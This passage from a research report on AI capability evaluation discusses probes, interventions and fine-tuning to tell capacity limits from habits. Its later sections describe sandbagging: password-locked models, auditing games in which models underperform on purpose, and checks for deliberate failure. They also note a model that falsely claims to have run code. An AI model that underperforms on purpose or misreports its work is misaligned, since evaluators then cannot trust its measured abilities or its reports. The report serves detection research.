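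Better evidence comes from new runs that changed how three of the models worked but kept the budget the same. The models could use tools and had to try every problem once before using a second budgeted step on any of them. On programming problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average rose from 2.60 to 4.10 out of six, GLM-5.2's from 2.02 to 2.92, and Hy-3's from 1.00 to 1.56. The models had the same weights and no additional computation, so at least some of their earlier failures came from poor use of the budget. In a further check, merely having the other five problems in the prompt lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point on average, too little to explain the differences.

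The same rule lowered the mathematics scores of GLM-5.2 and Hy-3, and it lowered Hy-3's average on abstract puzzles from 1.22 to 0.48. The experimenters suggest that a brief attempt is more informative in programming, where the model can test its code by running it. An evaluator who tries a forced schedule should therefore treat an improvement as evidence of ability, but not a decline as evidence of a limit.

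Training can also change how a model divides its effort. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave models three problems to answer in a fixed order with 512 tokens in total. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 1.53 right answers when the easy problems came first and 0.49 when the hard ones came first. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged 0.55 and 0.15. Training the smaller model to predict how many tokens each problem would take, and to skip those not worth trying, raised its averages to 1.08 and 0.93, so the order mattered much less.

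Most of this improvement didn't depend on predicting costs. With the hard problems first, a version fine-tuned only for correct answers already averaged 0.76. It may just have learned to write solutions short enough to fit.

### Tips and threats

Users have long claimed that models do better when users offer them a tip or threaten them. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompting Science Report 3* with difficult multiple-choice questions in science and other subjects. Offers and threats had no significant overall effect, but they raised accuracy on some questions and lowered it on others. The researchers found no way to predict which.

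The tipping test is a weaker test of whether models weigh effort against reward than Fan and colleagues' exams. Dean and Neligh paid the people in their experiment real money, but a model receives nothing from a promised tip and may have learned to ignore such promises. Most of the models in the tipping test also had no separate reasoning phase that a larger tip could lengthen. In the exams, the points counted towards the goal stated in the prompt, and the models could have moved thousands of tokens from one question to another.

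An evaluator who tries an incentive prompt should record the number of reasoning tokens as well as the score. If neither changes, the model probably didn't respond to the incentive, so the test provides little evidence about its ability. If the model writes much more and still fails, the failure is somewhat stronger evidence of a capacity limit, though the extra text may only repeat the same shortcut.

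### Habits that look like calculation

Hu and colleagues' models changed strategy when the problem changed, while Fan and colleagues' models hardly reacted when the same problem was worth more points. A habit fixed in training would produce both results. During training, a model can learn which methods tend to work on which kinds of problem, because the text shows the kind of problem and the method affects the reward. It has much less opportunity to learn from point values if every right answer earns the same reward regardless of the points stated in the prompt.

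A learned habit would also explain why models work through an exam in order. A model that has mostly seen one question at a time has had little practice leaving a question unfinished to save tokens for another.

The weak response to stakes is therefore evidence against the idea that models weigh effort against reward during the task, at least for the models and prompts in these experiments. But it can't be used to tell a learned habit from a capacity limit, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows why it is risky to assume a limit. Its effort in the exams was unrelated to the points on offer, yet a rule about the order of work was enough to raise its programming score by more than half.

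## Looking for the missing information inside the model

If a model still answers "two" on every variant and at every budget, information about the third leg may be missing from its internal activity, or present but with no effect on the answer. An evaluator with access to the weights can try to read that information from the internal activity with a measurement called a probe. The classifiers that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics question were probes.

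In a vision-language model, a vision encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A small network called a projector converts these vectors into a form the language model accepts, and the language model passes them through its layers along with the question. If a probe can read the number of legs from the projector's output, the encoder kept that detail and the failure arose later. If the probe finds nothing, that is weaker evidence that the detail was lost, because it may be there in a form the probe can't read.

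### Encoders that do better than the whole model

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, tested four vision encoders, each alone and as part of a combined model. They used combined models whose training had left the encoder unchanged, so any loss of accuracy had to come from the later stages. In one task, a dot marks a point in one picture, and the model has to say which of four lettered dots marks the matching point in another. To test the encoder alone, they took as its answer the lettered dot whose vector was most similar to the first dot's. They also gave the combined model a blank image to see how well it did without visual information.

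The table shows the results for DINOv2, the encoder that did best alone on five of the six tasks.

| Task | Encoder alone | Combined model | Combined model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match parts of similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match points in two views of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Say which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
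| Match art styles | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Find the odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

On most tasks, the real picture helped the combined model little or not at all, even though the information was still present inside the model. The same readouts generally recovered it from the projector's output and from the language model's layers, although on two tasks accuracy dropped sharply in the last layer.

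Fu and colleagues then looked for a remedy. They added up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt and adjusted them on 1,000 examples, which helped only slightly. They also trained the encoder, the projector and the language model separately, with 5,000 examples per task and the same number of adjustable weights each time. Training the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks, and it increased the model's attention to the marked points in the matching tasks.

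Even an optimised prompt helped little, so poor wording probably didn't cause the failure. The results suggest that the language model either lacked the skill to use the visual information or had a habit too strong for a prompt to change. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) compared the probe and the model on each item. In LLaVA-OneVision 7B, the researchers read the "values", the vectors that supply information about the picture when the model attends to it. The picture comes before the question in the input, so the question can't affect these vectors.

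| | Art style | Visual similarity | Matching points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 53.8% | 79.3% | 36% |
| Values right, model wrong | 33.3% | 18.5% | 7.5% |
| Values wrong, model right | 6.0% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Share of the model's errors that the values got right | 72% | 89% | 12% |

The last row follows from the others. For art style and visual similarity, the values contained the right answer to most of the questions the model missed. For matching points, they contained the right answer to only 12% of the missed questions, less than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In most of those failures, the information may therefore be missing, or this readout may be unable to extract it.

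Some visual information is also lost before it reaches the language model. LLaVA-OneVision's developers trained its encoder further, but Liu and colleagues found that the original encoder did better on all six of their probing tasks. The language model made up for this loss on only three.

### Points, shapes and faces without names

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose in *VLMs Need Words* that models leave visual information unused because the language model handles a picture by naming what is in it. If two points are both "the pedal", it can match the words without comparing how the points look. When the points have no names, it tries to match vague or invented descriptions instead.

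They tested this with matching tasks in which some items had familiar names and others didn't. For points on real objects, they sorted about 23,000 questions by whether the reference point had a common name, like a bicycle's pedal, or didn't, like the junction of the handlebars and the stem. For shapes, they compared ten common ones, such as stars and circles, with randomly generated squiggles. For faces, they compared celebrities the model could identify with computer-generated strangers. The same image generator produced both sets of faces. All the faces were of East Asian men, so the model couldn't use sex or ethnicity as a clue.

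The models answered either immediately or after reasoning in words. The probe, which needed no training, compared the vectors for the reference item with those for each of the four options and picked the most similar option. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL 2B.

| Items | Immediate answer | Answer after reasoning | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named points | 36.6% | 57.4% | 68.7% |
| Unnamed points | 32.4% | 42.2% | 60.2% |
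| Common shapes | 54.1% | 97.3% | 100% |
| Squiggles | 29.0% | 27.3% | 74.2% |
| Celebrities | 77.1% | 59.2% | 97.2% |
| Unknown faces | 41.1% | 37.4% | 70.8% |

The model's accuracy on squiggles was 29.0%, barely better than chance, while the probe's was 74.2%. Reasoning in words raised the model's accuracy on common shapes by 43 points but didn't help with squiggles. Such reasoning lowered the larger Qwen3-VL 8B's accuracy on squiggles from 57.1% to 37.7%. In one example, the 2B model wrote that the reference squiggle had a "roof-like" top, wrote that a wrong option had the same feature, and chose that option.

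The probe also did worse on squiggles than on common shapes, so part of the model's difficulty may be that squiggles look more alike. InternVL3.5 14B is a better comparison because the probe was about equally accurate on both (89.5% on common shapes and 90.4% on squiggles). The model's best accuracy still fell from 90.9% on common shapes to 32.6% on squiggles, and that drop can't be explained by squiggles being harder to tell apart.

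The pattern was less consistent for points on real objects. In two of the weakest models, InternVL3.5 2B and Gemma 3 4B, the gap between the probe and the answers was larger for named points than for unnamed ones. Shahgir and colleagues think these models were too weak at the task for names to help much.

### Reading the layers word by word

Shahgir and colleagues used the Logit Lens to check whether the models were naming things internally. A language model's last step turns its final vector into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The Logit Lens applies this step to vectors from earlier layers to show which word each one is closest to.

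For a patch from a picture of a star, the method produced unrelated words such as "and" at the early layers of Gemma 3 12B. It produced words such as "triangle" and "pointed" at around layers 31 to 33, "star" at about layer 34, and "five" later. For a patch of a squiggle, it produced "legs".

Shahgir and colleagues then measured how much the words for two items differed. If *A* and *B* are the sets of words read from the two items' patches, the distance between them is

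$$D(A,B)=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If one shape gives "star", "pointed" and "line", and another gives "circle", "round" and "line", they share one word out of five, so the distance is 0.8. Common shapes and known faces had larger distances than squiggles and unknown faces from layer 4 onwards in both models examined. This supports the naming account, but it doesn't show that the models used the words to choose their answers. Familiar items might produce more distinct words because the model represents them more distinctly.

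### Teaching names or teaching the comparison

A stronger test is to teach the model names for the squiggles. Shahgir and colleagues fine-tuned two models to name ten squiggles, using ordinary words such as "brick", human names such as "John", or random strings such as "0QK2Z2". This training did not include matching shapes between pictures. In a separate experiment, they trained the models on 1,000 examples of the matching task and tested them on new squiggles. The table shows the accuracy of immediate answers on squiggles.

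| Training | Qwen3-VL 2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Names: random strings | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| Names: human | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Names: ordinary objects | 86.0% | 50.5% |
| Direct training on matching | 98.7% | 98.7% |

Arbitrary names helped both models. After the training, Qwen identified the reference as a brick in its written reasoning, found the option that was also a brick, and chose it. However, the probe's accuracy rose too, so learning the names had made the squiggles easier to tell apart inside the model, and the gain doesn't come only from better use of information that was already there. Some training questions also asked which of two lettered shapes had a given name, which may have helped the models answer questions with lettered options. Training on the same pictures with the names shuffled at random would show how much of the gain came from consistent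 names.

Direct training had a larger effect, and the models could apply it to shapes they had never seen. Qwen's accuracy on mazes of moderate size rose from 34.2% to 99.4%. Its accuracy was lower on much more complex shapes, at 61.4% for the most tangled squiggles and 62.8% for the largest mazes. The words found with the Logit Lens were less distinct after direct training than after training on ordinary names, even though accuracy was higher. The models had apparently learned to compare shapes without naming them.

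The gains on photographs fit this explanation less well. Training on squiggles raised Qwen's accuracy by 15.7 percentage points on named points but only 5.7 on unnamed ones, and Gemma's results followed the same pattern. If the training had mainly taught comparison by appearance, accuracy on unnamed points should have risen at least as much. Part of the benefit may have come from learning to find the marked points, which would help with both kinds.

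Shahgir and colleagues conclude that these failures reflect a learned shortcut and not a fundamental limit of the models' design. The direct training shows that the architecture can do the task, but not that the models already had the skill. Before that training, Qwen may have been able to compare squiggles but used words instead, or it may have had no usable way to compare them. The probe can't distinguish these possibilities either.

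### When both halves know the concept

Another failure looks more like a missing connection than a shortcut. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) joined vision encoders to language models using paired pictures and text, leaving out pairs that mentioned or showed certain things, such as zebras. The encoder had already learned to classify zebras, and the language model could answer questions about them.

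In the largest version, based on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the combined model named the missing things in 21.5% of test pictures, compared with 87.3% when the training included them. In a smaller version that wrote captions, the figures were 1.2% and 84.0%. With more powerful connecting networks, the smaller version still reached at most 2.2%. Even the 21.5% may be too high, because the filter may have failed to remove some pictures of the missing things. A stricter filter roughly halved accuracy.

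Gideoni and colleagues explain this by a mismatch between the ways vision and language models represent concepts. Suppose the encoder's vector for "zebra" is the sum of its vectors for "horse" and "stripes". Any linear map *T* from vision to language must preserve that relation:

$$T(v_{\text{zebra}})=T(v_{\text{horse}})+T(v_{\text{stripes}}).$$

If the language model's vectors don't have the same relation, no linear map can send all three concepts to the right places. Gideoni and colleagues tested such relations with 15,455 analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". The right concept was among the text models' top ten guesses more than 75% of the time, and among the vision models' top ten less than 45% of the time. The researchers attribute the mismatch to differences in what pictures and text contain, and expect it to persist however large the models become.

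The analogy test doesn't rule out a linear map, because relations in real models are only approximate. If the concept vectors are linearly independent, some linear map sends each one to its target. That map could act as a lookup table and fail on new concepts, so the experiment with missing pairs is better evidence than the theorem.

In this report's terms, the zebra failure is a capacity limit at the level of skill, because the information reaches the encoder's output but the model never learned to connect it with the word. This may be easy to fix, since the model recognised toothbrushes much more often when the filter missed about 20 examples that spelled "toothbrush" as two words.

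A different strategy might also get around part of the limit. The model called one zebra a black and white striped giraffe and described a pizza as a round pie with a crust, so some visual detail was reaching its text. It might find the right word if it first wrote a careful description and then worked out what fitted that description. Gideoni and colleagues didn't test this approach, and they counted an answer as correct only if it contained the name.

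The zebra and squiggle results are consistent because naming a zebra requires linking vision to a word, while matching squiggles requires only comparing visual vectors. Models learned to make that comparison without names through direct training.

Leg counting may need both. Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 models with different encoders and found that those with better-matched vision and language representations did better on several tests, including one that involves counting the legs on altered animals. The correlation was close to zero on two visual reasoning tests. But 26 of the 37 encoders were fine-tuned versions of standard ones, so the models weren't fully independent. Also, nobody corrected the mismatch to see whether the errors disappeared.

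### What a successful probe leaves open

Liu and colleagues and Shahgir and colleagues both report probe results from the best place they found in the network. Choosing that place with the answer key inflates the score. LLaVA-OneVision 7B has 28 layers with four sets of values each, which gives 112 places to probe. If 112 probes guessed independently on the 234 art-style questions, which have two options each, the best would score about 58%. The best actual probe scored about 81%, so choosing the best place can't explain that result, or the 74.2% on squiggles. This choice matters more for gaps of a few points, and an evaluator should choose the layer using half of the items and report the score on the other half.

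A probe also gets help that the model doesn't. Shahgir and colleagues gave their probe the exact location of each item and a rule for comparing the items, while the model had to find the labels and work out the task. The model's high accuracy on common shapes shows that it could do both when allowed to reason, which makes the squiggle result more convincing.

A trained probe can solve even more of the task itself. Fu and colleagues trained an additional network on a separate set of pictures to read depth from the encoders, so the 88.7% they report partly reflects what that network learned. They used fixed comparisons for the other five tasks. One control is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned answers. If it learns those nearly as well as the real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the model.

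In the peacock case, a trained probe could use the same shortcut as the model. A probe trained on ordinary animals can learn to recognise the species and output its usual number of legs, and it would score almost perfectly without using any information about the legs in the picture. The evaluator therefore has to train and test the probe on altered animals, with the number of legs varied independently of the species.

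Information can also be present but arrive too late to be used. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues report that many vision-language models recall facts less well than the language models they are built on. They argue that to recall a fact about a pictured object, a model must first represent the object, then retrieve what it knows about it. If the model finishes representing the object after the layers that normally retrieve facts, a probe will find the object's identity, but the model will still fail to recall the fact. That would be a limit on computing steps within a single pass. Writing the object's name as a token sends it through all the layers again, which may be why reasoning in words helped Qwen so much with common shapes.

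A failed probe doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. On one set of art-style questions, Qwen3-VL 8B was right 73.0% of the time after reasoning in words, while Shahgir and colleagues' probe reached only 68.2%. Information that a probe barely detects at one stage may also become available later. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) blocked the exchange of information between one part of an animal, such as a cat's ear, and the rest of the picture. When they blocked it only in the encoder, the language model largely made up for the loss by using the surrounding patches, but the part became much harder to identify when they blocked it in the language model too.

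### Changing the internal state

An intervention can show whether information affects the answer, which a probe alone can't do. The experimenter changes part of the model's internal activity and observes what happens to the output.

Liu and colleagues found that some "keys", the vectors that determine how much attention each patch receives, hardly varied from one picture to another. They prevented the text from using these keys in the last ten layers. On a test that asks whether an object is in a picture, LLaVA-OneVision's score rose from 78.1 to 81.2, without any training. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen keys in those layers worked less well. Blocking the unvarying keys in the early layers instead lowered the score to 65.1.

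The model must already have had the information needed for the additional right answers. But the gain was about three points, so this interference explains only a small part of the model's errors. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, 2026) describes another intervention that requires no training. It uses the attention in a model's deep layers to highlight the relevant parts of the picture. This improved accuracy in four families of models, much as masking the misleading parts of an animal improved leg counting.

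An evaluator could test the peacock failure more directly by running the model on the normal picture and the three-legged version, then copying the activity for the patches around the extra leg from the second run into the first. Copying a background area of the same size would be a control. If the answer changes from "two" to "three", the later layers can use the copied information. If it stays at "two" even though a reliable probe detects the extra leg, the information is present but doesn't affect the answer under that prompt.

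The evaluator could then add worked examples of counting plain shapes to the prompt and repeat the test. If the copied leg now changes the answer, the model can use the information without any change to its weights, which is strong evidence that it was relying on a strategy that takes less computation. If the answer still doesn't change, the model may lack the skill, or the examples may not have been enough to stop it from using that strategy.

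## Training the model further

If neither new prompts nor changes to its internal activity get a model past "two", the evaluator can train it on examples of the task and see how quickly it improves. If a little training restores the performance, the model probably had most of the skill already and only had to learn when to use it. If the model needs a lot of training, the training may have taught it the skill.

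The number of examples is a crude measure of how much training a model has received. A model can learn far more from a page of worked solution than from the letter of the correct option, and it may learn almost nothing from a poor solution. What the model learned also matters. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) points out that a model can do well on its fine-tuning examples by exploiting a cue that happens to go with the right answer in them, without getting better at the task in general. If every example shows a three-legged bird, the model may only learn to say "three". The evaluator therefore needs to test whether the improvement transfers to animals and numbers of legs that the training left out.

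### Counting the bits

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure training by the information the model takes from it. Before the model trains on an example, the experimenter notes the probability *q* it gives to the right answer. The example then costs −log₂ *q* bits, so a one-in-four guess costs 2 bits and a certain right answer costs nothing. If $\ell_i$ is the cost of the *i*-th example and $L$ is the finished model's average cost on new examples, the excess description length is

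$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i-L).$$

Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, a loss of 2 bits per example, and both end at 0.2 bits after 1,000 examples. The first reaches 0.2 bits after five examples, so its total loss above that level is 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits. The second improves at a constant rate over all 1,000 examples, so its total is about 900 bits. The two models have identical scores before and after training, but the second needed 100 times as much information.

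To test this, Donoway and colleagues taught models a skill such as multiplication beforehand, then measured how much information they needed for a related task. The earlier teaching cut the amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. In models that already had the skill, each additional example added less information than the one before, whereas in models that lacked it, the information per example could rise at first. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to several model families and kinds of task, reports that a single example sometimes brings out much of a model's best performance.

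The number of weights that have to change gives a similar measure. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed as much as half the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Even at 32 bits each, 100 weights can store only 3,200 bits, which leaves little room for a new skill.

A strong habit can distort these measures. If a model gives "three" a probability of 1% when it sees the altered peacock, the first example takes 6.6 bits to encode. It would take only 2.3 bits with a model that knows nothing and guesses evenly among five answers. The rate at which the number of bits falls is therefore more informative than its starting value. The number also drops quickly at first as the model learns the format of the answers, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output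 that contains the answer. The result also depends on the training method, so two models are comparable only if the evaluator trains them in the same way.

### Recovering a skill that researchers hid

Researchers can test whether quick recovery is evidence of an existing skill by using models they know have the skill. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to answer like a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the skill without the password.

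| Hidden skill | Further training | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with long answers, such as writing code | One good demonstration | Often most of the skill |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | A few hundred correct answers | Most of the skill |
| Explaining errors in code | Good reference explanations | A quick improvement that stopped well short |
| Several tasks | Demonstrations by a weaker model | More than the weaker model's own level, but often far less than the full skill |
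| Writing code and explaining errors | Reinforcement learning without demonstrations | Most of the skill, if the starting answers were good enough |
| Mathematics | Reinforcement learning from very poor starting answers | Much less |

The last three rows show how a real skill can fail to appear. Reinforcement learning works by rewarding good answers the model happens to produce, so it fails if the model produces none. Training on weak demonstrations can also fail to bring out the skill, and adding more of them didn't help. An evaluator who trains a new model on an older model's answers may therefore underestimate the new model.

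Training mostly transferred well. Models trained on 512 demonstrations from one branch of mathematics usually did as well as models trained on 512 from all branches. But training on a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the others. The locks may also have been unusually easy to undo, since Greenblatt and colleagues added them to models that were already trained. In a small experiment with models that had the lock from the start of training, recovery took two to four times as much data.

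*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later test in which the evaluators did not know which models were underperforming. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and a second team had to identify those two. When the second team could fine-tune the models, it trained a model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem and kept the version that scored highest.

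One demonstration of the tested task recovered the hidden performance in both models and in the two from an earlier practice round. *The Elicitation Game* had also found that a few examples could unlock a skill. Four recoveries out of four are still compatible with a true miss rate of up to 53%, by the formula for repeated failures.

Honest models improved too, one by 10 percentage points on graduate-level science questions and another by 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. Taylor and colleagues count such gains as false alarms because they wanted to know which models were underperforming by design. The gains are less misleading as evidence about ability. A single worked answer can't teach a model much science, so most of the improvement on the science questions probably came from knowledge the model already had.

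In tic-tac-toe, treating quick improvement as proof of an existing skill would have been a more serious error. After one example, most models won nearly every game, but a little training had taught them a new shortcut. Their opponent always played the same way, so repeating the moves in the example was enough to win.

The size of a gain can also mislead. Training raised the score of Oak, one of the two underperforming models, by 35 points on a hacking test, although the password raised it by only 13. Keeping the best version from a training run inflates the result. On a test with 100 questions and a true score of 50%, chance moves a single score by about 5 points, and the best of ten independent scores will on average be nearly 8 points too high. That wouldn't explain the whole 22-point difference. The training may also have taught Oak something, or the password may not have brought out everything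 Oak could do.

Transfer between tasks was an unreliable sign of deliberate underperformance in this experiment. Cedar, the other model that underperformed, did so on many tests, and training it on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points. Oak underperformed only on the hacking test, and training it on other tasks didn't raise its score there. A model that wasn't underperforming also gained 10 points on reasoning tasks after training on a programming problem.

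### A control that learns more slowly

The evaluator needs a comparison because an honest model can also improve after one example. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained models with a hidden behaviour and control models without it. They added a small set of trainable weights to each model and adjusted only a random fraction *p* of them. They then divided the resulting score for the behaviour by the score after training all the added weights.

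When only some of the weights were trained, usually 3 to 25%, the models with the hidden behaviour learned it much more readily than their controls did. Neither kind of model learned anything when too few weights were trained, and both learned the behaviour when all of them were. Ten prompting attacks had failed to distinguish these models from their controls.

The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B occasionally claims to have run code that it hasn't run. At *p* = 5%, the model reached 64% of the full-training score for this behaviour. It reached 0% for lashing out at the user and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had never found in it.

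These are tendencies rather than skills, since any of the models could write an angry reply. Kane and colleagues haven't shown that the method can tell a model that never counts from one that can't count. Donoway and colleagues' figures don't settle the question. Learning a missing skill took more information, which should require training more weights. But each weight could also take in much more information when the skill was missing. Training a small set of weights began to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per weight when the model already had the skill, and only at 1 bit or more when it didn't. These differences work against each other, so a limit on the number of trained weights won't necessarily hold back a model that lacks the skill before it holds back one that has it.

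In the peacock case, the ideal control would be a model of similar size known to count badly even on plain shapes. If training on 50 examples improves both models equally, they are probably learning the task or a new shortcut from the examples.

### New skills or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new skills or makes it more consistent at what it could already do. The dispute mostly concerns training on problems with checkable answers, which is how developers produce many reasoning models.

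The best-known evidence for the second view comes from Yue and colleagues in 2025. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* describes their finding that trained models solve more problems than the originals when each model gets a few attempts per problem, but fewer when each gets many. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, and after training it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. With one attempt per problem, it solves an average of 10% of the problems before training and 45% after. With 128 attempts per problem, it solves almost 100% before training and 50% after. The training has made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

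*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues the opposite. It defines a capability by the probability of success on each problem, and counts a problem as reliably solvable if at least one attempt in eight succeeds. The researchers invented four algebraic systems, such as a cipher for movements along a line, so that the problems couldn't have been in the models' earlier training data. They trained models from three families on single operations only and tested them on chains of two to five. Of the problems a model had failed all 128 times, 22.6% became reliably solvable, with an average success rate of about 60%.

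This happens because small improvements in each step multiply across the chain. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it completes a five-step chain with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, that probability rises to about 17%. In the experiment, the product of the single-step accuracies predicted success on whole chains well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

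This result supports both sides. The trained models have a new capability by the paper's definition. But a model with a 0.24% chance of solving a problem would fail 128 times in a row about 73% of the time, and would almost certainly succeed at least once in 2,000 attempts. Some of the 22.6% may be problems that the model could already solve at a similarly low rate before the training. The model was also already producing correct single steps. Splitting the problem up and voting on each step, as Meyerson and colleagues did with the Tower of Hanoi, might have solved some of the chains without any training.

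Distinguishing a missing skill from an unreliable one is more useful here than calling a skill "new". To show that reinforcement learning had supplied a missing skill, an experiment would have to start with a model that almost never got even the individual steps right. Such training also has the least to reward in that case, as in Greenblatt and colleagues' mathematics experiment. For a safety evaluation, a model that sometimes gets the individual steps right is close to having the whole skill, whatever its score on complete problems.

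Training can also remove skills. In the algebra experiment, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some operations they had mastered, while the Qwen models largely kept their skills. An evaluator should run each training test on a fresh copy of the original model, because training from an earlier test may cause a failure in a later one.

### Underperforming on purpose

A model may recover quickly after training because it had been using a shortcut or because it had been underperforming deliberately, so the evaluator needs another way to distinguish the two. A model using a shortcut fails on items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, regardless of the test's purpose, while a model that scores low on purpose should do better when it has no reason to expect consequences.

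*Propensities Please* (2026) uses this contrast. The models get instructions that give them a reason to underperform on tests of dangerous skills. They then answer data-analysis questions with no mention of such a test or with a note saying that a high score will lead to the removal of the skill. If they score lower on the same questions with the note, the cause can't be a lack of ability. It could be distraction, which can be checked by comparing scores with a note of equal length about something harmless. Equal scores with and without the original note are weaker evidence, because a model might treat the questions as such a test in both conditions.

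Clinicians who suspect a patient of faking memory loss look for scores below chance. Someone who has forgotten everything will get about half of two-option questions right by guessing, so a score well under half suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) applied this test to three small models, using ten-option questions, where chance is 10%. When told to underperform, the models did not score significantly below chance in any of the 12 combinations of model and subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two models largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, chose option E or F 58% of the time, so its accuracy rose by 33 points on physics questions where E was correct.

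When asked for the least likely option, two of the models could avoid right answers, and their accuracy fell as low as 2.4%. A model can also score close to zero without any intention to fail, for example by recalling an animal's usual number of legs when asked about an altered animal. Below-chance accuracy is therefore suspicious only on ordinary items, where a shortcut should do well. Another possible sign of deliberate failure is an unusual preference for certain answer positions, though *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) warns that a capable model could avoid showing it.

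Asking the model whether it is underperforming helps little. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the ordinary model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed on 3 of 11 questions about underperforming, and a smaller Llama model did so on 6.

The auditing game best shows how these checks work together. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing internal activity, the second team had classified one of the five models correctly. After another 80 hours with access to training, it had classified two correctly. Probes for deception flagged Cedar, but they also responded to harmless quirks of style in other models. Taylor and colleagues later tried adding random noise to the weights, which can disrupt underperformance. The best score under noise was 9% above normal on tests where the models underperformed and 4% above normal where they didn't, too small a difference to identify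 a single case.

Examining the model's internals may eventually work better. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested four models, both with instructions to answer correctly and with incentives to answer wrongly. They identified the attention heads whose activity became least coordinated with that of related heads under the incentives. Switching those heads off recovered more of the lost accuracy than switching off the same number of random heads, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the model was answering honestly. However, to choose the heads, they needed a condition in which they knew the model was trying.

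Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that the difficulty is partly one of principle, because no test of behaviour can distinguish a strong model from a weaker one if both give exactly the same answers. A safety argument based only on behaviour therefore has to assume that the model cooperated. Mahran's argument covers the worst case and doesn't show how often models fail to cooperate. The experiments don't show this either, because researchers built or instructed the models to underperform. A model that underperformed without being built or instructed to might be easier or harder to catch.

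Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers focus on recovering the performance, since training on the tested task works whether or not the underperformance is deliberate. The cause still matters for the rest of the evaluation, because a shortcut in leg counting casts doubt on results from similar visual tasks, while deliberate underperformance on one test casts doubt on every other test whose result the model might have an incentive to influence.

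### Fifty examples or fifty thousand

Suppose two vision-language models each count the legs correctly on 5% of altered birds. The evaluator trains both on altered birds with one to five legs, in equal numbers, without changing the vision encoder or the token budget. Model A reaches 90% on new birds after 50 examples and does almost as well on altered insects and furniture. Model B needs 50,000 examples to reach 90% on new birds, and it still fails on everything else.

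With five equally common answers, each label carries 2.3 bits, so Model A's 50 labels carry about 116 bits. That is plenty of information for choosing among methods the model already has, but very little for building a method of counting objects in pictures. The evaluator can conclude that the original 5% was not a capacity limit and that Model A already had most of the skill. If the skill were dangerous, a regulator should assume that anyone able to fine-tune the model could obtain it with very little effort.

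The result doesn't show that a user without access to training could reach the skill, or why the model wasn't using it. Habit and deliberate underperformance would both produce the same result. Before relying on it, the evaluator should train another copy of the model on the same pictures with the answers shuffled, and train a control model, one that counts badly, on the pictures with the correct answers. Neither should improve much.

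Model B's success on new birds shows that, at least for birds, its encoder passed on enough information and it had enough computing steps. It probably lacked the skill, and training on 50,000 examples gave it a narrow version. A regulator can reasonably treat the cost of collecting that many good examples as a barrier to misuse, though a cheaper route may exist.

The slow recovery is still weaker evidence than Model A's quick one. Poor examples can hold back a model that has the skill, and Oak's failure to improve after training on other tasks shows that a model may have a skill even if such training doesn't improve it. The evaluator can check the procedure on a skill Model B is known to have, such as counting plain circles. This involves locking the skill behind a password in a copy of the model, then trying to recover it with 50 examples of similar quality. If that works, the failure of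 the first 50 bird pictures is stronger evidence that Model B couldn't count legs. If it doesn't, the training method may be at fault, and the evaluator has learned little about whether Model B had the skill.
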